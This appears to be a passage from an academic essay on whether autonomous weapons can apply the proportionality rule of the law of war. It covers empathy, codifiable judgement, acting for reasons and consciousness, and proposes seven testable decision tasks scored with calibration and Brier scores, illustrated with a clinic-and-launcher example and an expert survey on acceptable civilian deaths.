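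A better comparison would involve people who share others' feelings very little but plan well and control their impulses. Researchers could test whether these people keep promises that have become burdensome when they think nobody would find out if they broke them. If they did, affective empathy would look unnecessary. If they broke such promises much more often than equally self-controlled people who do share others' feelings, Aaltola's view would gain support. The study couldn't show what a being with no feelings would do, since everyone in it would have some.

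The argument about weapons is more practical. Heyns had mentioned compassion, and Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that it restrains soldiers from killing civilians. Heller answers that soldiers who can feel compassion can also feel fear and anger, which may lead them to panic or want revenge. Semler cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who suggests that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than people because they feel neither fear nor frustration.

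Both sides make claims about conduct. Suppose that over a year, compassion leads the soldiers of one battalion to hold their fire thirty times when their orders allowed them to shoot, and fear leads them to fire on eleven harmless cars. A machine with no emotions would spare the eleven cars but might lose the thirty acts of restraint, unless its designers found another way to produce them, such as making it wait whenever it was unsure. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing real figures for soldiers and machines, and the answer may differ between a siege and a patrol.

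But compassion sometimes goes beyond the law. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier he sees washing in a river, but he might be unable to bring himself to do it. A machine that followed the law perfectly could fire, and Heller's test of compliance would not count this against it. Examiners could include this case in their scenarios, but they would first have to decide whether sparing the soldier is admirable or a mistake, since he may go on to kill someone.

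### Judgement without a rulebook

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) look for objections to autonomous weapons that better technology couldn't remove. One is that moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that nobody can reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. They argue that machines can exercise only codifiable judgement, because programmers have to give them step-by-step instructions, and conclude that no machine can exercise moral judgement.

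They rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement responds to the details of each case without using general principles. Even philosophers who favour principles often say it takes judgement to see when one applies. Véliz agrees and gives the example of a programmer who wants a machine to avoid making people suffer. He might tell it not to make them cry, but then it won't vaccinate children. If he adds an exception for vaccinations, the machine will still refuse to let a widow talk about her husband, and he will need another exception.

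The proportionality rule fits this picture fairly well, because no one has found a formula for "excessive". The argument's weak point is its premise about programming. In *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal scholar John Danaher objected that a machine could infer its own principles from large sets of sample cases. Its programmers would write only the learning procedure. They might give the machine thousands of decisions that people had marked as right or wrong, and the procedure would adjust the numbers in its program until its answers mostly matched the marks. The machine could then judge new cases without anyone having written down a principle for it to follow.

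A trained program follows rules at every step, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about lies or promises. "Codifiable" can therefore mean either that people could state moral judgement as principles that anyone can apply without already having good judgement, or that some computation would give the right answers. McDowell gives reasons to deny the first, but the argument about machines requires denying the second. Dreyfus, whom Purves and colleagues cite, thought that no list of instructions could reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use when they decide. Recognising a friend's face in a crowd seems to take knowledge of that kind. Nobody can write down how to do it, but trained programs recognise faces.

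This doesn't prove that a machine can learn moral judgement, which may be much harder than recognising faces. Dancy's view suggests a test for it. He holds that a feature which counts for an act in one case can count against it in another. The truth of a remark is usually a reason to make it, but not if the remark tells a murderer where his victim is hiding. Testers could keep reversals like this out of the training examples and see whether the machine still detected them. Véliz predicts that machines will fail in cases unlike any in their training. If a machine's mistakes were concentrated in unfamiliar cases and people's were not, she would be right about that machine.

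Purves and colleagues claim much more. They admit that they may be wrong about morality or machines, but say that if they are right, their objection holds "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". A machine that judged unfamiliar cases as well as thoughtful people do would make this claim hard to believe. They could still say that the machine was only matching its answers to morality and not judging, but that is much closer to their other objection.

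### Acting for the right reasons

Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement, but is slow and chooses a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a machine that can't use moral reasons but chooses a wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues concede that machines may make fewer mistakes about facts and timing, but their second objection would apply even if machines also made moral decisions as good as ours. They think that whoever decides to kill in war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't. A machine that spares a child, for example, doesn't do so *because* she is a child who has done nothing to deserve harm.

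They support this with two imaginary soldiers. One enlists because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. His country happens to be fighting a just war against them, and he obeys every rule. The other is a sociopath who feels no reluctance to harm anyone but also follows the rules. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. An army may fail to screen out a few such recruits, but it would be much worse to recruit them as a matter of policy. They suggest that deploying autonomous weapons is like adopting that policy.

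Learning from examples can't answer this objection, because training improves the machine's choice of targets and the objection applies even if the machine chooses well. The objection's main premise is moral, like the demand that an apology involve regret, so challenging it requires argument.

The racist soldier is a poor comparison for an autonomous weapon, because his hatred disturbs us and a machine doesn't hate anyone. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that a weapon that can't act for the right reason can't act for the wrong one either, which may make it preferable to ordinary troops. The sociopathic soldier is a better comparison. But part of our unease about him may come from a suspicion that he will behave badly when no officer is watching, and being told to assume he won't doesn't fully remove that suspicion. If so, good evidence that a machine behaves well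 unsupervised should reduce our unease about it.

Purves and colleagues say that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if the weapons were morally much better than soldiers. They also discuss a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine but not to an ordinary one, because this mine would choose whom to kill and would do so without the right reasons. They accept that it would still spare civilians better than an ordinary mine. This is sensible, but it makes the objection look rather minor, since an army could avoid it entirely by laying mines that blow up anyone. Purves and Jenkins later wrote with Skerker, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

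We can partly test the other premise, that machines can't act for reasons. We can often find out what a person's reasons are by asking what he would do if things were different. If the racist soldier would lose all interest in the war if the enemy belonged to his own group, justice was not his reason for fighting. A tester could vary a machine's cases as she varied the emails about the heater, changing only whether the person it is targeting is a civilian. She could also examine the program to see whether it represents this fact and whether altering the representation changes the decision.

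Semler thinks that a being acts for a moral reason if it believes an act is right, wants to do what is right and therefore acts, whether or not it is conscious. Purves and colleagues think that taking a consideration as a reason involves an attitude that a machine can't have, such as keeping the consideration before one's mind. The tester's results are relevant to whether a machine can do this if it means using the consideration when deciding, but may not be if it means having a conscious thought.

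### A requirement that may have no test

The definition of phenomenal consciousness does not mention humans, but it may still be impossible to tell whether a machine is conscious. If zombies are possible, a machine could scream or plead without feeling anything. A machine might also be conscious without showing any such behaviour. The problem is worse with language models because they have learned from many human descriptions of pain. We would expect a model to write "that hurts" in appropriate places whether or not it felt pain.

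Véliz grants that she can't prove that algorithms, or even rocks, aren't sentient. She thinks there is too little evidence that algorithms feel anything, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims they do. This is fair for rocks, since nothing a rock does suggests a feeling. But asking for proof is fair only if something could count as proof. Véliz suggests that a sentient machine would probably need a body like ours, because part of what we feel is our heart beating faster or our skin rising in goose bumps. Similarity to humans, which the definition left out, is therefore used as evidence of sentience.

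People make the same comparison with one another. A woman who knows that burns hurt her assumes that they hurt other people, who have similar nerves and also pull their hands away. The inference is weaker for beings less like her. It is therefore weak for machines, but this doesn't show that machines feel nothing.

Brain research could provide evidence of consciousness in a machine, in addition to the machine's behaviour and bodily likeness to humans. Researchers can show people an image so faint that they see it only half the time, and compare their brain activity when they report seeing it and when they don't. From such comparisons, researchers can build a theory about which process makes an experience conscious, then look for that process in a machine. Finding it would be evidence for anyone who accepted the theory. A critic might object that the theory explains only access consciousness,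 which allows people to report the image, and leaves out what seeing it is like. If she would raise this objection to every possible theory, nothing found inside a machine could change her mind.

No machine can meet a requirement that specifically calls for human judgement. But if the requirement is consciousness, and consciousness can't be tested, nobody knows whether a given machine meets it. Neither the manufacturer of an autonomous weapon nor its critics can then establish whether the weapon is conscious.

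A requirement of consciousness would be easier to assess if we knew what consciousness contributes to a decision. If it makes people notice suffering they would otherwise miss, examiners can test for the ability to notice suffering instead. If it matters even when it changes no decision, a government that required it would have trouble applying the rule. Its inspectors would need a sign of consciousness they could check, and the obvious one is whether the decision-maker is human.

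Semler considers the claim that robots shouldn't sentence criminals. Someone who argues for this on the grounds that robots aren't conscious has to explain why a judge should be conscious. They might say that a person facing ten years in prison deserves a judge who knows what it is to be lonely or afraid. People can debate this reason without knowing what, if anything, the robot feels. It would also count against a human judge who had never thought about what ten years in prison are like.

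## What a proportionate decision requires, task by task

Judging whether an attack is proportionate takes several abilities that examiners can test even if they can't tell whether a machine is conscious. One is predicting how many people will be in a clinic at dusk. We can describe each ability by the information the decision-maker has, the answer it must produce, and how that answer should change when the facts change.

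In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller argue that comparisons of soldiers with autonomous weapons should begin with a list of the cognitive tasks that either must complete to obey a rule. They make two such lists for the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. In one case, an attacker spots a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked where enemy forces are operating. The attacker has to recognise that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck, not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies, not ammunition. An examiner can check all four answers, because whoever loaded the truck knows what is in it. The proportionality rule needs a longer list, and some of the answers are harder to check.

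### Seven tasks

The two estimates and the comparison come from the proportionality rule. Article 57 adds the duty to cancel. It also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose the options likely to harm civilians least. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, complains that Human Rights Watch left these precautions out of its first report on the weapons.

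Six of the seven tasks below therefore come from the law. The seventh, giving reasons, comes from Moor's point that decisions made under fuzzy standards are hard to assess without reasons. The division into seven tasks, the signs of failure and the choice of measures are proposed here, not taken from the law, and a lawyer might divide the work differently.

| Task | Takes in | Produces | Sign of failure | Measure |
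|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate civilian harm | the weapon, the buildings, who is likely to be nearby and when | a range of outcomes, with a probability for each | outcomes given a probability of 0.1 happen half the time | calibration and the Brier score |
| Estimate military advantage | the target's role, the state of the fighting, both sides' plans | the probability of success and what success would change | the same value for a tank that is firing and one far from the front | Brier score on predictions that someone can check |
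| Compare harm with advantage | both estimates, and a standard for how much harm an advantage can justify | excessive, not excessive, or too close to call | added expected harm makes an attack more acceptable | contradictions per hundred pairs of cases; correct answers in clear cases |
| Look for less harmful options | the aim and the available weapons, targets and times | feasible alternatives, with estimates for each | choosing an attack when a known alternative achieves as much and harms fewer people | share of planted alternatives found |
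| Stop when facts change | news that arrives after the decision | continue, suspend or cancel | carrying on after a school bus arrives | share of necessary cancellations made in time, and number of needless ones |
| Notice when information is too poor | the evidence, its age and its gaps | decide, find out more, or hold off | equal confidence in fresh and stale reports | error rate in the cases decided, beside the share declined |
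| Give the reasons that moved the decision | the decision and whatever produced it | the considerations for and against | removing the stated reason changes nothing | how often decisions change as the reasons predict |

The table does not specify what the decision-maker is made of or require that there be only one. An officer might do all seven tasks alone, or a headquarters staff might share them with a program that makes the estimates, in which case examiners can score the whole team.

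Some uses of autonomous weapons make few demands on these abilities. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use them against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. If the expected harm to civilians is zero, there is no harm to weigh against the military advantage. But the ICRC describes a recent trend towards looser limits on where armed forces use these weapons and against which targets. The tasks become harder as the weapons move closer to towns.

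### Estimating the harm

Armed forces estimate harm to civilians with a procedure called the collateral damage estimate methodology. As Schmitt describes it, planners consider how precise the weapon is, how far its blast reaches, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely people are to be inside. The result determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, but it doesn't settle whether the attack is proportionate. Schmitt has no doubt that programmers could give a machine a similar procedure, and he expects the results to be about as reliable, since the existing method depends heavily on algorithms.

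The specification requires a range of outcomes with a probability for each, because a single number can describe very different risks that anyone deciding on the attack would want to distinguish. "About four casualties" could mean that four people live next door to the target, or that the blast will probably hurt nobody but has one chance in ten of bringing down a ward with forty patients in it.

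A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a probability of 0.1 happen about one time in ten, the things she gives 0.4 happen about four times in ten, and so on. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far forecasts are from what happened:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

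In a hypothetical set of ten attacks, four harmed civilians. One forecaster gave every attack a 0.4 probability of harming civilians. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell the dangerous attacks from the safe ones, and she scores 0.24. Another forecaster gave 0.9 to the four that harmed civilians and 0.1 to the six that didn't, and he gets a better score of 0.01. Examiners should therefore look at both calibration and the score. They can apply the score to a range by asking several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attack will hurt anyone and whether it will hurt more than ten people.

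The score treats forecasts that are too low and too high alike, but low forecasts put civilians in more danger, so examiners also need to record the direction of the errors. Very rare disasters are a greater problem because they may not occur in testing at all. If a system puts the chance of destroying a full hospital at one in a thousand, 200 trials will probably include no such disaster even if the true chance is twice as high.

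Cancelled attacks are also hard to score, because nobody learns how many people they would have harmed. If examiners score only the attacks that went ahead, they leave out the ones the decision-maker thought most dangerous. They can avoid this by asking for forecasts that don't depend on an attack, such as how many people will be in the clinic at seven o'clock.

### Why military advantage is harder

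Schmitt thought military advantage would be harder for machines to estimate than the risk to civilians, and Sassòli (2014) agrees. In a passage of *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that Heller quotes, Sassòli says that evaluating the advantage is an autonomous weapon's greatest difficulty in applying the proportionality rule.

Schmitt uses an example to show how the military advantage of an attack depends on the rest of the fighting. Attacking a command post, when the attack is expected to kill five civilians, brings a greater advantage early in the conflict than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Likewise, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a greater advantage than destroying one far from the front.

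Part of the difficulty is getting the information. A drone above the clinic can count ambulances, but it can't see that an enemy general has decided to retreat tomorrow, which would make destroying the launcher much less valuable. Sassòli says a system would need constant updates about military advantage. A lieutenant in a trench needs them too, so this part of the problem isn't unique to machines.

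Another part of the task is deciding what counts as an advantage. Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, reports that the United Kingdom and many other states count the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. On this reading, the gain from destroying one tank during an assault on a base includes the gain from taking the base. He also describes a claims commission that found an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station proportionate partly because its purpose was to press Eritrea to accept a ceasefire. Some lawyers would call that advantage political rather than military. A decision-maker can't settle the question by studying the power station more closely, so examiners have to state which advantages count before they test anyone.

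Examiners can then ask for an estimate in parts that someone can check. For example, "The attack has a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher, and if it does, there is a 0.7 chance that fewer than ten rockets will hit the town next week" contains two forecasts that they can grade with the Brier score, while "This attack will help us greatly" is too vague to grade. Nobody can observe how the week would have gone without the attack, but examiners can run the same war game several times with it and several times without it.

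A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, is more optimistic than Schmitt. It argues that machines face no inherent problem in estimating either harm or advantage, because commanders already use programs that simulate an attack's effects. This argument is more convincing for physical effects, such as collapsing walls, than for predicting an enemy general's plans.

To reduce what the machine has to work out, Schmitt suggests that people could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target, such as a tank, after judging that this level would generally be proportionate. The level would have to be very conservative, and operators would have to be able to change it as the war went on. The machine could then adjust it within limits, for example by accepting more harm if it found many tanks together, or by changing the level depending on whether a tank was moving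 towards or away from the front.

Under this arrangement, people do much of the comparing before the machine takes off. Sassòli has something similar in mind when he says that targeting requires no subjective value judgement that a machine could not make, since he is writing about machines that apply parameters set by people. If the people set the level for a tank far too high, the team gets the comparison wrong even if the machine applies the level perfectly.

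### Attacking now or waiting until dusk

The staff college's scenario, in which an enemy rocket launcher stands beside a clinic whose patients go home at dusk, can show how the estimates fit together. Assume that the launcher won't fire before tomorrow, and that a decision-maker arrives at these invented figures:

| | Attack now | Wait until dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harming no civilians | 0.6 | 0.9 |
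| Probability of harming 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of harming 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected number harmed | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of destroying the launcher | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The expected number is the average over many attacks with the same probabilities. It is (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.1 × 20) = 3.5 for attacking now and (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5) = 0.5 for waiting. Waiting is slightly less likely to succeed because the crew may drive the launcher away.

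Whatever the launcher is worth, waiting is safer for civilians, both on average and in the worst case. It reduces the expected harm by 3, the chance of harming anyone from 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of harming twenty people from 0.1 to zero. The only advantage of attacking now is an additional 0.1 chance of destroying the launcher.

To decide whether that is enough, we need to know how much harm the advantage can justify. Let *V* be the largest expected number of civilian casualties that would be acceptable if the attack were certain to destroy the launcher. Assume also that a 0.8 chance of destroying it justifies 0.8 times as many. Then attacking now is acceptable if 3.5 is no more than 0.8*V*, and waiting is acceptable if 0.5 is no more than 0.7*V*. Attacking now is the better choice only if the extra 0.1*V* is worth more than the extra 3 casualties, which means that *V* must be above 30.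 This gives four possibilities:

- If *V* is below about 0.7, both attacks are excessive.
- If *V* is between about 0.7 and 4.4, only waiting is acceptable.
- If *V* is between about 4.4 and 30, neither attack is excessive, but waiting is better.
- If *V* is above 30, attacking now is better.

Arithmetic gives the boundaries but not *V*. Two commanders could accept every figure in the table and still disagree because one sets *V* at 3 and the other at 40. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Someone has to decide how much harm destroying a rocket launcher can justify. Who should decide is a separate question from whether a decision-maker can apply the answer.

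The figures also leave smaller questions open. An attack now would most likely harm no civilians, so a commander who took "expected" to mean "most likely" would count the harm as zero. The average is a safer reading because it includes the one-in-ten chance of harming twenty people. But it treats that chance as no worse than two certain casualties, and some people think a single large disaster should count for more than it does in the average. They would need a more complicated rule than multiplying by *V*.

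A value of *V* between 4.4 and 30 doesn't make it lawful to attack now, either. The ICRC says that harm to civilians can be lawful only if attackers took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it and did not expect it to be excessive. An attack may meet the second condition but fail the first because waiting was feasible. Schmitt describes the duty as choosing the means that will harm civilians least "without sacrificing military advantage". Somebody still has to judge whether accepting a 0.7 chance of success instead of 0.8 is a sacrifice. I think it is a small one, and that it would be hard to defend three extra expected casualties to avoid it, but the arithmetic doesn't prove this.

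### Counting both sides in lives

Winter proposes weighing the deaths and injuries an attack causes against those it prevents, which would supply a value for *V*. He takes the idea from Michael Newton and Larry May, who recommend comparing similar things "whenever feasible".

Suppose that every casualty in the clinic example is a death and that the launcher, if it survives, will kill ten people in the town. On average, attacking now would save eight lives and cause 3.5 deaths, a net gain of 4.5 lives. Waiting would save seven and cause 0.5 deaths, a net gain of 6.5. Under Winter's method, both options are permissible and waiting is preferable. If the launcher would kill forty people, the net gains are 28.5 for attacking now and 27.5 for waiting, so attacking now is preferable.

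Winter thinks the proportionality rule is already utilitarian because it weighs gains against harms. Utilitarianism judges acts by the happiness and suffering they produce, and Winter turns to Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, for a method of measuring them. Officers, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers, rather than the machine, would set the values before the war, more calmly than a soldier whose life is in danger could. States could also publish their values, or agree to give civilian harm more weight than they do now. As evidence that governments already assign such values, he cites the US Department of Transportation, which valued a statistical life at 9.6 million dollars in 2016.

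These are good reasons for making the values explicit, but they don't determine which values to choose. Winter admits that his method leaves open how to compare one death with a dozen serious injuries. He then recommends Bentham's seven dimensions of pleasure and pain, which include intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected. A programmer who followed this advice would record how long an injury lasts but still wouldn't know how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

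Heller objected that the things being weighed are often dissimilar, like a tank and vital civilian infrastructure. A defender of Winter could try to convert everything into lives. If the infrastructure is a waterworks, he would have to estimate how many people would fall ill without clean water, how many of them would die, and how many people the tank would otherwise have killed. Each estimate depends on how long the war lasts and where the tank goes next. And if nobody died but 30,000 people had to carry water home for a year, he would also have to decide how many deaths that hardship equals.

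Winter's method moves much of the difficulty from the comparison to the estimates, which is sometimes an improvement because evidence can correct an estimate. The method works fairly well for a launcher that is about to fire on a town, but badly for a bridge that an army may or may not need next month. Newton and May's "whenever feasible" seems a better guide than a rule that everyone must always count in lives. Petman would reject any fixed rate, such as three civilians for every tank.

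Winter also reads the rule as forbidding harm that is greater than the gain, whereas the treaty forbids harm that is "excessive" in relation to it. Van den Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, calls it tempting to picture a scale, with neither side excessive as long as the two balance. But somebody might hold that an attack should save at least three lives for every civilian it kills, and neither that standard nor Winter's involves a mistake in arithmetic. Under the three-for-one standard, with ten lives at stake in the town, attacking now would be excessive because it would have to save 10.5 lives and would save only eight. Waiting would not be excessive, because it would have to save 1.5 and would save seven.

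### Comparing consistently

Examiners can test how well a decision-maker compares harm with advantage even if they don't agree on *V*. For example, they can check that added expected harm never makes an attack more acceptable to it, other things equal. They could present the launcher case ten times, changing only the number of patients in the clinic. A decision-maker that refuses the attack when it expects four casualties but approves it when it expects eight has contradicted itself, whatever the launcher is worth.

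The examiners have to keep the advantage fixed when they change the harm, so that other things are equal. An attack on an army headquarters with twenty civilian cleaners may be more acceptable than an attack on an outpost with two, because the headquarters matters more to the enemy. The examiners can also keep the harm fixed and check that a greater advantage never makes an attack less acceptable.

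Another test uses pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the town's name, the civilians' nationality or the order in which the facts appear. If the verdict changes in 12 pairs out of 100, the decision-maker is 88 per cent consistent on those pairs. Examiners should also check which details changed the verdict, because twelve changes that all went against civilians of one nationality are much more worrying than twelve scattered at random.

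Examiners can also infer what value of *V* someone is using from their answers to different cases. A commander who refuses to attack the launcher now, when she expects 3.5 casualties and a 0.8 chance of success, is treating *V* as less than 4.4. If she then approves an attack on an identical launcher that is certain to succeed and will harm six people, she is treating *V* as at least 6. She may have a good explanation, such as an objection to the chance of harming twenty people at once, and the examiners can then check whether she objects to it in other cases.

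Passing these consistency tests shows that a decision-maker is applying a standard, but it could pass them all by refusing every attack or by approving every attack. Examiners therefore also have to include some cases with clear answers, which help to show whether the standard is tolerable. Examples are the camp where refugees are knitting socks and the ammunition dump with a farmer nearby. Heller adds the case of a target like bin Laden, where he thinks only massive harm to civilians would be excessive.

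### Finding alternatives, stopping and holding off

In the clinic example, someone had already thought of waiting until dusk. Often the decision-maker has to find the alternative itself, and if it compares only the harm and advantage of the attack it was asked about, it may miss a much better one. Schmitt says that an army may not use an autonomous weapon against electrical substations if attacking transmission lines could feasibly achieve the same purpose with less risk to civilians. Examiners could hide one such alternative in each of fifty scenarios and count how many the decision-maker finds. A smaller bomb on another continent shouldn't count, because Article 57 requires only feasible alternatives.

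The facts may change after the decision. Heller notes that a cruise missile can take up to fifteen minutes to reach its target, during which civilians may come and go. Examiners can send news at different moments and record whether the decision-maker reacts in time to call off the attack. The decision-maker must also interpret the news correctly. Schmitt recalls that in 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

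News about military advantage matters as much as news about civilians. If the launcher's crew surrender at five o'clock, an attack at dusk no longer achieves anything. If they start preparing to fire on the town within minutes, the case for waiting no longer holds, because destroying the launcher at dusk would not save the people it had already hit. The decision-maker must then redo both estimates. A system that cancelled whenever anything changed would handle the school bus case well but not this one, so examiners need to count needless cancellations too.

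Sometimes the right answer is that nobody knows enough yet. Schmitt says that a weapon that can't satisfactorily identify a person as a lawful target must treat that person as a civilian and include any expected harm to them in the calculation. Examiners can take evidence away to test whether a decision-maker recognizes when it knows too little. If the only source for the clinic's closing time is an informant who last visited three weeks ago, the decision-maker should widen its range of possible casualties or ask for a new report. If it gives the same narrow range as before, it has failed to account for the missing evidence.

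Holding off is risky, since the launcher may fire. Suppose one system decides 60 cases out of 100 and makes 3 serious errors, while another decides 95 and makes 20. The first is wrong in 5 per cent of the cases it decides and the second in about 21 per cent. Most people would prefer the first for attacks near a clinic, but a ship under missile attack might not survive if its system held off in 40 cases out of 100. Examiners should report both the share of cases a system decides and its error rate, and let whoever uses the system say how much delay is tolerable in that kind of fighting.

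### Checking the reasons

A decision-maker might score well on all this for reasons that would alarm us. It might recommend waiting until dusk because most of the attacks in its training examples took place at night. So the specification requires it to give its reasons, and examiners check them by changing the facts, as the tester did with the emails about the heater. If it says it recommends waiting because of the patients, but still recommends waiting, and can give no other reason, when the patients are in another town, then they were not the reason for its recommendation.

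The test can mislead when two reasons support the same decision. The system might also prefer dusk because the launcher's guards go to dinner then, so it would rightly keep waiting after the patients had left. Examiners should ask for all the reasons and change them both one at a time and together. They should also change facts that the system did not mention. If replacing the name of one ethnic group with another reverses the decision, the system's explanation was incomplete.

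Human explanations need the same check. An officer may sincerely say that he approved an attack because of the launcher's range, even though he would have refused if the clinic had treated his own side's civilians. Passing the check would show that the decision depended on the stated considerations, which a reviewer needs to know to predict the next decision.

### Proportionality in policing and constitutional law

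Winter limits his argument to war because proportionality has come to mean slightly different things in other parts of the law. In policing, the biggest change is in whose harm counts. A police officer must count the suspect's death, whereas a soldier applying the proportionality rule does not count the death of an enemy fighter. The United Nations' principles on police use of firearms also allow officers to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. An officer may not shoot a fleeing thief dead to recover stolen paintings, however valuable they are. The comparison therefore needs a different standard that excludes some gains. The other six tasks carry over with few changes, and looking for a less harmful option becomes even more important.

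Constitutional courts in many countries ask whether a law that restricts a right has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve it, whether a milder law would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the restriction. If a city bans all demonstrations after a riot, a judge can ask how likely another riot is and whether a different route would prevent it. The Brier score can measure the accuracy of riot forecasts, but no casualty count represents what people lose when they can't protest. Judges can still be tested for consistency. A judge who strikes down a one-week ban but upholds a one-year ban with the same benefits has made the same mistake as the commander who refuses an attack at four casualties and approves it at eight.

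## Testing people and machines against the same specification

To compare a machine with people on these tasks, we need to know how well people do them. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) wrote in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* that nobody had yet tested whether experts can apply the proportionality rule reliably, and described an experiment they had run with two colleagues to find out. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) presented the same experiment in *Unreliable Protection*, in a journal of international law.

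### How many deaths experts would accept

The team recruited 289 academics from eleven countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 Americans with no special knowledge. Everyone read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions said that no attack that did less harm would achieve the same thing, so nobody could avoid the question by suggesting a smaller bomb or a later attack.

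Participants who accepted that the target was military then had four choices. They could allow the attack only if no civilian died, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians died, name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers first asked some participants whether the attack would be permissible if it killed 30 civilians, to see whether merely mentioning a number changed people's answers.

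Nobody has a list of correct answers to such questions, so the researchers looked for three signs of reliability. Experts should roughly agree with one another, accept more deaths when the target is more valuable, and ignore irrelevant details such as the order of the two targets. The table gives the answers of those who named a number. The median is the middle answer in each group, and the "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters.

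| Most civilian deaths accepted | Academics | Officers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

A quarter of these academics would call off the attack on the headquarters if it would kill more than 50 civilians, while another quarter would accept 500 deaths or more. A few people gave enormous numbers, which raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448, although their median was 50.

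The experts did better on the other two signs. They chose "no deaths" or "almost any number" less often than lay people did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. Lay people didn't reliably distinguish between the targets. The figure of 30 influenced academics and lay people, and the order of the targets also influenced academics. The researchers found neither effect among officers.

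Statman and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement. Lawyers and philosophers didn't differ much from each other, and neither did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered more. Americans tended to name higher numbers and to agree less among themselves, but the other groups didn't agree well either. The researchers divided the width of the middle half of each group's answers by the group's median, and proposed that a reliable group should score no more than 1. A group with a median of 100 and a middle half from 50 to 150 would just pass. The scores ranged from 1.15, for non-American academics judging the headquarters, to 5.43, for American officers judging the same target.

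### Disagreement and the ability to compare

Each participant's number in the experiment is roughly their *V*, the most harm that destroying the target could justify. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan similarly describes the missing figure as a multiplier needed to convert military value into a permitted number of deaths. He says "Nobody can actually say what this number should be", though he and his colleagues had hoped that experts would supply it.

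Some of the spread may also come from different estimates of what the attack would achieve, as the jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests in a reply printed with Statman and colleagues' report. One officer might think the enemy would be paralysed without its headquarters, and another that deputies would take over within the hour. They could then give very different numbers even if they agreed on how many deaths a given advantage can justify. A later experiment could test this by telling all participants that the attack would, for example, delay an enemy offensive by a week. If their answers still varied as much, different forecasts couldn't explain the spread.

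Statman and colleagues conclude that experts who can't reach reasonable agreement on a question can't claim to know the answer. That is fair if the question is how many deaths are acceptable, but it doesn't show that none of these experts can compare harm with advantage. An officer who accepts 30 deaths for the headquarters and 10 for the air base may be applying her standard consistently, and so may a colleague who accepts 300 and 100, in which case they have the same ability despite their different standards.

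Agreement with experts is therefore a weak test of a machine, except in clear cases. One machine might accept 60 deaths for the headquarters and another 450, and both answers would fall within the middle half of the academics' answers. Since the experts also differ from each other, a machine that differs from one of them doesn't necessarily lack the capacity. In their comments on the findings, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman say that experts do agree in clear cases, where the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the military value. They suggest that the drafters of the rule may have had only such extremes in mind.

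*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the experiment, argues that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, another lawyer who replied to the report, thinks the rule was never meant to supply a number. He thinks it protects civilians by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where they can and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had failed to take all the precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

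If Cohen is right, examiners should give more weight to the precautions than to the comparison. That would make both people and machines easier to test, because an examiner can hide a safer route to the target in a scenario and check whether the person or machine finds it. The comparison would still be necessary, because someone who has taken every precaution and still expects 200 deaths has to decide whether to attack.

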